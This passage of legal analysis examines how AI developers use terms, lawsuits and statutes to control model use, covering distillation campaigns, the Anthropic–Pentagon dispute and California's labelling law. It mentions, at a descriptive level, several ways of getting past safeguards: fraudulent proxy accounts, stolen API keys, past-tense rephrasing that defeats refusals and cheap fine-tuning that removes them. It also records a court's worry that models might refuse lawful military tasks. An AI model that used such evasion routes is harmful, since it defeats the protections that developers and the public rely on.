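The user must also bypass the technical measure itself. In a 2004 case that Variant describes, a company got into a competitor's database with a password that the competitor had issued to somebody else. The court rejected the circumvention claim because the company had bypassed the need for permission, not a technical barrier. Three years later, another court thought Ticketmaster would probably win such a claim against a firm whose bots got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from machines.

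Trained refusals probably don't qualify as access controls. Henderson and Lemley point out that users can get past them by accident, for instance by phrasing a request in the past tense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office took the view that bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning in a way that avoids them, was not circumvention under the statute.

Trespass to chattels is a tort that protects physical goods, including servers, from interference. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel's real objection was to their content, and the California Supreme Court held that sending them was not a trespass because they did not damage or impair Intel's computers.

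A developer that objects to a question about explosives has the same difficulty, since that question strains a server no more than one about cooking. Heavy automated traffic might be different. In November 2024 a judge let X pursue a trespass claim against Bright Data after X alleged that scraping had caused server failures and delays. But Variant points out that customers who pay for each request are using capacity the developer wants to sell.

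### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The developers mostly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

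Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It reported that the laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models through networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. No court has tested this evidence. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a normal technique, which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. A Chinese AI expert made the same point in reply to a later accusation, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*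 (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. So the dispute is mainly about how the laboratories got the answers and whose permission they needed.

OpenAI and Google had reported similar attempts to copy their models in February, according to Just Security, and more accusations have followed. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of taking 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot disputed the accusation. In September, three US security agencies, including the FBI, made their own accusations against Chinese AI companies (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese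 AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*).

In a different kind of allegation that month, Anthropic claimed that Chinese laboratories sent their own customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). If so, those customers were using Claude without knowing it, so they could hardly have agreed to Anthropic's terms or intended anyone to break them.

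### Which claim reaches whom

The people who opened the accounts are the easiest to sue. Someone who accepted Anthropic's terms under an invented name has normally still made a contract, which Anthropic can enforce or cancel for fraud. The terms require accurate account details and ban training competing models. Anthropic also has a CFAA claim against people who came back after it banned them. Its CFAA claim against someone who lied to open a first account is less certain, because Anthropic did give that person access.

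A proxy service that opened the accounts itself is liable in the same ways. It also broke Anthropic's ban on unapproved resale, which is less likely to be preempted because it has little to do with copying. If the service instead bought log-in details from genuine customers, it induced them to break their promise not to share those details.

A laboratory whose own staff opened accounts for it is probably a party to the contract with Anthropic. A laboratory that bought access from a proxy service probably is not, so the natural claim against it is interference with the proxy's contract. It would struggle to deny that it knew about the terms, because Anthropic publishes them. A Chinese developer that has to buy Claude through a network of false accounts also has good reason to suspect that the seller is breaking them.

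The timing of the purchase also matters. A laboratory that sends millions of prompts through the proxy service, or orders a set of answers in advance, encourages the breaches as they happen. It may also have accessed Anthropic's computers without permission through the proxy. If a laboratory instead buys answers that a broker has already collected, it has not accessed any computer, and the broker broke the contract before the two met.

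Sometimes there may be no breach to induce. Henderson and Lemley observe that AI companies generally let customers share outputs, so a customer who runs questions for somebody else may be within the terms. Anthropic's terms partly close this gap because, as Variant notes, they also forbid customers to help anyone else build a competing model. A customer who sold answers without knowing how the buyer would use them could still argue that they had not helped build one.

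Anthropic could also sue a laboratory for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly benefiting at another's expense. Courts often hold that copyright law displaces this claim. In Reddit's case, however, the federal judge held that it did not, because Reddit had accused Anthropic of bypassing safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance, not just of copying. Anthropic could cite that ruling against a laboratory that used fraudulent accounts, though doing so would be in tension with its own defence against Reddit.

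None of these claims applies to someone who downloads the laboratory's finished model. That person has made no promise to Anthropic, has not accessed its computers and has not persuaded anyone to break the terms. The same is true of an American company that trains on the Chinese model's answers. Variant reports that Thinking Machines did this for its Inkling model. Anthropic's safety argument is largely about these later users. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that the danger grows if a laboratory publishes the weights.

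### Whether anyone has sued

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 February that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three laboratories. No AI developer appears to have sued any of them over distillation since then. The main American developers have instead shared information to help detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), and have looked to governments for new laws and sanctions.

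Distance is one likely reason. The litigator Sarah Tishler told The New York Times that a US court would struggle to deal with this conduct because so much of it happens outside the United States, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Anthropic might win a judgment against a company in China and be unable to enforce it there.

A lawsuit between two American companies may provide a test sooner, though it concerns trade secrets in the hidden instructions that steer an AI product, not a safety condition. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Doximity in 2025. Variant reports that OpenEvidence accuses Doximity of using false medical credentials to extract these instructions, known as system prompts.

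Microsoft brought the case that comes closest to being about safety. In December 2024 it filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over its Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to access OpenAI's models. It accused them of using stolen customer keys (codes that work like passwords for programs) and custom software to get into the service and produce abusive images, including sexual images of real people. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that members of the group resold access to others, with instructions for misusing it.

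CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* lists Microsoft's claims, which were based on the CFAA, the ban on circumvention, trademark and racketeering statutes, trespass to chattels and interference with contract. Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract, even though it said the images broke its terms of use. That makes sense, because a thief who uses a customer's key has not accepted the terms. The interference claim is harder to understand, since a customer whose key was stolen has not necessarily broken a promise. The access claim is much more straightforward, because the defendants had no right to enter the system for any purpose.

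Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February, accused four named people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, of providing the tools and stolen keys. It also made claims against seven people not yet named, whom it described as end users. Four of the seven had allegedly made abusive images, while the other three had got into the service but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms. Microsoft could sue all seven on the same basis because its main claims concern how they got in, not what they did afterwards.

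A judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group used, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois because a parallel criminal case was possible, but kept the right to refile them. The lawsuit does not appear to have produced a contested ruling on whether any of the claims are sound.

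## Controlling use by withholding access

A developer that runs its own model can often stop a user by refusing to answer, without suing anybody. A bar can turn away a drunk customer who never promised to stay sober. In Hohfeld's terms, the bar has a privilege not to serve the customer, so it doesn't need a right against them. Likewise, Anthropic can refuse to tell the travel company's customer how to make an explosive, even if that customer never agreed to its usage policy.

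Withholding access gives a developer less than a legal right would. The developer cannot use it to recover damages or to make users delete answers they already have. It also works only on people who still need something from the developer.

The terms still matter because the developer may have promised its own customer access. If Anthropic cut off the travel company for no reason, the company might sue for breach of contract. A usage policy in that contract can give Anthropic a lawful reason to end access. The policy can therefore help Anthropic control the end user even though only the travel company agreed to it.

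### Monitoring and suspension

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, uses separate safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy. The training and safeguards affect anyone whose question reaches the model, while the policy depends on somebody's agreement.

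When monitoring detects misuse, a developer can block the answer, warn the account holder, limit what the account can do or suspend it. If the question came through the travel company's booking assistant, Anthropic could still block the answer, but it might see only the company's account and not know who typed the question. It would probably need the travel company's help to keep the customer from trying again, and it could threaten to suspend the company if the company refused. If the company bought access from a reseller, Anthropic could put the same pressure on the reseller, preferably under a contract that requires the reseller to cut off customers on request. The end user would then lose access without having promised Anthropic anything.

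Suspending the travel company would also cut off the customers who only wanted a hotel. A banned user can come back under another account, as the proxy services did, though doing so may give the developer a claim for unauthorised access.

Safeguards can also block people with good reasons for asking. A developer can block a prompt on suspicion, whereas to win a suit for breach of contract it would have to prove that the user had broken the contract. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

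### Models on somebody else's computers

Withholding access doesn't work once people have downloaded the weights, because the developer can't block their requests or suspend their accounts. At most, it can decline to release its next model.

A developer can lose the power to withhold access without publishing its weights. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, to the US Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025) or to one of its main contractors. Once the model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. Lin called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

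Anthropic's position is therefore close to that of an open-weight developer. The main differences are that Anthropic knows who has the model and can decide whether to supply the next version.

### How the military obtained Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors have also built Claude into products they sell to the government. In July 2025 the department made an agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, to bring AI into more of its work.

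The partners agreed to a usage policy written for the department. By January 2026 it had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons choose and attack targets by themselves.

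Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, appears to have been one intermediary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

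Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the "Terms of Service of their existing contract with our Prime contractor" clearly allowed the use. By his account, the terms were in a contract between Anthropic and a contractor, which put the department in much the same position as the end user in the hosted chain. The department may have accepted some restrictions itself in the July agreement, but Lin did not need to decide whether it had.

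### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

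On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made this demand a general procurement rule by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the limits on use come from public law rather than from the vendor.

The rule also creates a problem for intermediaries. A contractor that has promised Anthropic to prevent mass surveillance cannot safely promise to allow the department any lawful use, unless Anthropic releases it from the first promise. A clause allowing any lawful use is also only a promise, like a usage restriction, so a vendor could sign it and still deliver a model whose training made it refuse some lawful requests. The government's lawyers later made a similar argument, that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour whatever the contract said.

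Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets his department exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A developer's freedom to withhold its model is therefore limited, at least if the government reads that Act correctly.

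Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to military work. In early March he formally designated the company under two statutes.

The department then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts, which was in effect a flow-down clause against Anthropic. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about doing business with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue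 in 2026.

### Two lawsuits

On 9 March Anthropic sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It needed two lawsuits because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit.

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which blocked the measures before her until she could decide the case. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports that she delayed the injunction for seven days to let the government appeal. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold. The injunction neither required the department to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to another supplier.

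On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her main evidence was that Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that Michael, in the memorandum justifying the designation, had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to consider it a greater risk. She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment by excluding it from federal work without first giving it notice of the case against it or a chance to reply.

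Lin also held that the designation went beyond section 3252 of title 10. That section covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she thought it was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

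The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions were no defence, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

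Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch Claude off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also held that the late notice had done no harm, since Anthropic had eventually replied and Hegseth had not changed his mind.

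Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the Act such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and becoming a security threat.

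The two courts interpreted different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. But the courts disagree about why the department acted. The D.C. Circuit thought the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. The timing fits either explanation, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the criticism. Lin's stronger evidence was what Hegseth and Michael wrote. She also noted that the department had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while similar restrictions were in place. The day after the formal designation, she added, Michael emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

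They also weighed the technical risk differently. Lin relied on evidence that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers had argued at a July hearing that models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to check as it would check hardware. Testing would probably reveal a model that refused ordinary military tasks, but it is less able to rule out unwanted behaviour in rare situations. That is true of every developer's models, and the government accepted in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others.

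| Measure | What it did | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Section 3252 designation | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Set aside by Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 Act | Excludes Claude from the department's supply chain, including through contractors | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

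On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

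### Whether the restrictions bound the department

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's usage restrictions bound the department. Anthropic was trying to undo a punishment, not to enforce its policy. If the department had used Claude in a forbidden way, Anthropic's clearest claim would have been against the partner that accepted the policy. To sue the department itself, Anthropic would have needed to show that the department had also agreed to it.

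Anthropic did not claim a right to make the department accept its terms. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its contract terms. Lin also accepted that the department could stop using Claude, so the lawsuits were about what more the government could do.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still weaken safety conditions in government work. The majority treated Anthropic's influence over future models as part of the risk. On that view, a developer gives the department a reason to exclude it by openly training a model to refuse a lawful military use. Writing the restriction only into a contract may make exclusion less likely, but the developer then has to trust the customer to comply.

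### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the president and the American people should make those decisions, not "unelected tech executives". Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An officer under attack may not have time for that. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

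Amodei replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His main defense of the ban on autonomous warfare was that Claude was not reliable enough for it. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

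That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto. Hegseth himself said the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The government's argument would be stronger if every leading developer kept the same restrictions, or if the military depended too heavily on Claude to switch in time.

The reliability argument is a better reason for Anthropic not to supply Claude for autonomous weapons than for the department never to use it for them. The department could hear the warning, run its own tests and decide to accept the risk. Surveillance is different because the people at risk are members of the public, who are not parties to the contract. An "any lawful use" clause protects them only as well as existing law does, and Anthropic complained that existing law is out of date. Congress could change that law,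 but until it does, somebody has to decide whether the military may use AI in ways that legislators never considered.

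## Laws that give private terms public force

A legislature could settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War by writing the limits into a statute, which binds people whether or not they agree. Instead of writing every limit itself, it can require developers to pass particular rules on to the people they supply, or punish people who break rules that developers have written. It can also ignore the developers' terms and impose duties directly on anyone who modifies or misuses a model.

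### Making developers pass on a rule

California's AI Transparency Act is meant to help people find out whether a picture, video or recording came from AI. It requires companies that make AI image, video and audio generators to build in a hidden label, called a latent disclosure. The label records the company's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. The Act does not require labels on text.

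Someone with a copy of the system could switch off the labelling, much as a fine-tuner can remove a model's refusals. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally tried to prevent this by making providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users require their licensees by contract to keep the labelling function. If a provider learned that a licensee had removed the function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

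The Act, not the contract, imposed that last duty. A developer suing to make a former licensee stop might have to prove that it owned copyright in the weights, but the California Attorney General could seek an injunction without proving that anyone owned them.

These rules lasted about two months. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September California replaced them with an amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure:

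1. When a provider licenses its system, it must tell the licensee about the licensee's duties under the Act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice.
3. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copy or modified version, and to report back.
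4. If the licensee does not report, or reports doing neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General.

A provider therefore no longer has to mention labels in its licence, and it can send a notice instead of revoking the licence. The licence is now useful mainly for identifying who should get the notice.

The amended text (CalMatters, 2026) sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation for any "violator". The term appears to include a licensee who ignores a notice, whereas the 2024 version let the state seek only an injunction and legal costs against licensees. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, so the developer gains no claim of its own.

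In June 2026, while SB 1000 was still a draft, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting to compulsory licence revocation. Open-source licences are normally permanent, so that programmers can build on code without worrying that its author will withdraw permission. GitHub thought developers should only have to notify downstream users, which it said the EU's code of practice allowed.

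The free-software advocate Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that there was no real conflict, because licences such as MIT let distributors add their own terms and the GPL already ends for anyone who breaks it. Kühn added that widely used AI systems are not open source. Developers can add terms to future releases of MIT-licensed models, but not for people who already have a model released under a plain MIT licence. The final version of SB 1000 largely avoids this problem by making revocation optional.

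Suppose a programmer downloads an open-weight image generator, removes the labelling and uploads the result under an invented name. The developer may never find out, and the Act does not require it to investigate. If it finds out but cannot identify her, it has nobody to notify. But SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so the Act's main duties now apply to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The programmer probably fits that description, in which case she has to build in labels whether or not she accepted the developer's licence.

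From 1 January 2027, websites that offer model weights for download must not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the labels, so the site hosting her upload might have to remove it. This duty matters because the Act does little to restrict people who later use the copy. Someone who runs the stripped copy privately is not offering it to the public, and it is unclear whether a person who never accepted a licence is a "licensee". The Act also does not restrict someone who receives a generated picture and strips its label, though from 2027 it forbids large online platforms from knowingly doing so.

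Congress could also override the Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would displace state AI laws.

### Punishing people who break a developer's terms

Two bills in Congress would let a developer's terms help determine whom the government punishes. They are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act, S. 5252). Both target foreigners who distil American closed models, as Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing. The bills would protect only closed models, meaning those whose owners keep the weights private and control access through their terms.

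Both bills define a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to copy the model or to develop, train or improve another one. The person doing it must also do at least one of the following:

- get round technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
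- break the owner's terms, if those terms specifically forbid using the model to develop or train others

Under both bills, breaking a developer's terms is enough by itself to make training on its model's answers an attack. Suppose two American developers sell access to similar models, and only the first forbids customers to train other models on the answers. A foreign laboratory opens an account with each, without deceiving either, and trains on both sets of answers. Under the bills, this is an attack on only the first developer's model. If the second developer then adds a similar ban, the same conduct becomes an attack on its model too. Either developer can also excuse the laboratory by giving it permission, because both bills exempt authorised training.

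In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court was wary of turning breaches of ordinary computer-use policies into crimes. Congress can be less cautious, and neither bill makes extraction itself a crime, but the terms a private company writes would still help determine who faces sanctions.

The bills also avoid the question of whether anybody owns a model. An "owner" is a US person with intellectual property rights, "contractual rights, or a combination thereof", that are sufficient to control other people's access to the model or use of it. A developer with no copyright in its weights could therefore still be the owner, and the government could act against a laboratory without first proving that the developer had an exclusive right. The developer would not gain a property right, since the definition applies only within the bill and neither bill lets developers sue anyone.

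Neither bill requires the laboratory to have agreed to the terms. A laboratory that reached Claude through a proxy service might deny having a contract with Anthropic, but it would still have bypassed a geographic restriction. The proxy service could also face sanctions if it is foreign and knowingly provides accounts that let people bypass such restrictions.

Although the bills are mostly about China and Russia, they cover any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. Read literally, they would apply to a British start-up that trains a rival to Claude on Claude's answers. An American start-up that did the same would face no sanctions under either bill.

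The main differences are in what happens to an attacker once officials have identified one.

| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | S. 5252 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public list of attackers | The State Department keeps it | The Commerce Department keeps it |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add an attacker | The Commerce Department must add every attacker it identifies |
| Attacks that can lead to the Entity List | Those that officials identify after their first assessment | Those in the first assessment and later ones |
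| Freezing assets | The president may do so | The president must do so |
| Waiver | None needed, because the sanctions are optional | The president can waive either penalty by certifying that this is in the national interest |

Companies generally need a government licence to send certain American technology, such as advanced chips, to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Freezing an organisation's assets is more severe, because it also stops Americans from doing business with that organisation.

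Under the House bill, officials could decide that a laboratory had broken a developer's terms but did not deserve sanctions. The Senate bill gives them much less discretion, so the breadth of its definition matters more.

Sanctions could also affect people who never dealt with the owner. If the president froze Moonshot's assets, an American company that paid Moonshot for access to its models would generally have to stop or risk penalties. It is less clear whether the company could keep running Moonshot weights it had already downloaded. Anthropic itself would have no claim against the company in contract or tort.

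Neither bill appears to have become law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection by late July, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026). In June, Huizenga also tried to attach it to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) moved the State Department's role to the Commerce Department. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Senator Bill Hagerty introduced S. 5252 with another Republican and two Democrats, and it still appears to be in committee.

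A third proposal is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, help companies counter foreign distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

The government can threaten a laboratory under existing law. In July 2026, Moonshot faced a threat of US sanctions over its Kimi K3 model, and a White House official accused it of distilling Claude the same month. The Commerce Department can already put foreign companies on the Entity List if it thinks they endanger national security or foreign policy. The bills would define the misconduct and set a deadline for investigating it, and the Senate version would also require the government to act on its findings.

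### Duties that don't depend on a licence

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. They must, for example, document how they built the model and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too, even without a contract with that company.

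Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁴. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

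This test works for a company that substantially retrains a model, but poorly for someone who strips out the safeguards. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals can cost less than a dollar and use far less than a third of the computing power that went into training the model. A regulator could argue that removing safeguards makes a significant difference to systemic risk however little computing power it takes, since the one-third figure is only a guide. But the person who removed them could cite the Commission's own test in reply.

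The guidelines also cover developers that keep their models out of the EU, as Tencent has done by releasing some of its Hunyuan models under licences that do not apply there. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. It must then document a model it did not train, which may be very difficult.

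A term in the developer's licence therefore has legal consequences for a company that may never have accepted it. But the term only determines who has the provider's duties. It does not make selling the product unlawful, and it gives the developer no right to damages.

Private terms have a similar effect under the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must normally give the company the information it needs to meet those duties, unless the provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

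Public authorities can also use laws that apply however a user obtained a model. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, filed *People v. Sol Ecom* against the operators of 16 websites that used AI to produce nude images of real people without their consent. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in six months. The city described how people had taken openly released image models and trained them further to make pornography.

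The city relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public officials seek penalties and injunctions against businesses that break other laws, including those against deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. It did not have to show that the operators had broken a model licence, or even which models they used. At least one operator settled in 2025, and several of the sites went offline or became unavailable in California. Operators can move abroad or restart under another name, as the proxy services did, so a public lawsuit has some of the same practical limits as a private one.

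Laws can also directly bind people who only receive an AI model's output. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. This applies even to someone who got the image from a stranger and has never used an AI model. An older federal statute makes it a crime to distribute instructions for making explosives, intending that someone use them in a violent federal crime.

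The explosives statute depends on a person's intent, but a usage policy often has to restrict requests by subject. A chemistry teacher and a would-be bomber might ask a model the same question, and the developer may be unable to tell them apart. A prosecutor usually has more evidence of intent, but often gets it only after someone has been hurt.

### Who should separate good uses from bad

Henderson and Lemley want legislatures, not AI companies, to decide which uses of a model are acceptable. They worry that companies will write terms that restrict research and competition as well as misuse. For example, a ban on bypassing safeguards also applies to researchers testing whether the safeguards work.

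Supporters of behavioural-use licences, such as Contractor and colleagues, answer that legislation is slow and that developers know their models' risks best. California's experience partly supports them. The legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024, postponed it until August 2026, and rewrote it within two months of its taking effect. By comparison, Anthropic's latest usage policy took effect five weeks after the company published it.

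Private terms can be written faster than laws, but the people they affect have less chance to shape them. GitHub and Kühn argued in public about a draft of SB 1000, and the legislature changed the draft before passing it. Anthropic's customers had no comparable chance to amend its policy, and the travel company's customers may not have known that the policy existed.

The argument from expertise is also stronger for some decisions than others. A developer is well placed to know whether its model can give accurate instructions for making a pathogen. That knowledge doesn't qualify it to decide which foreign companies should lose access to American chips, especially when those companies are its competitors.

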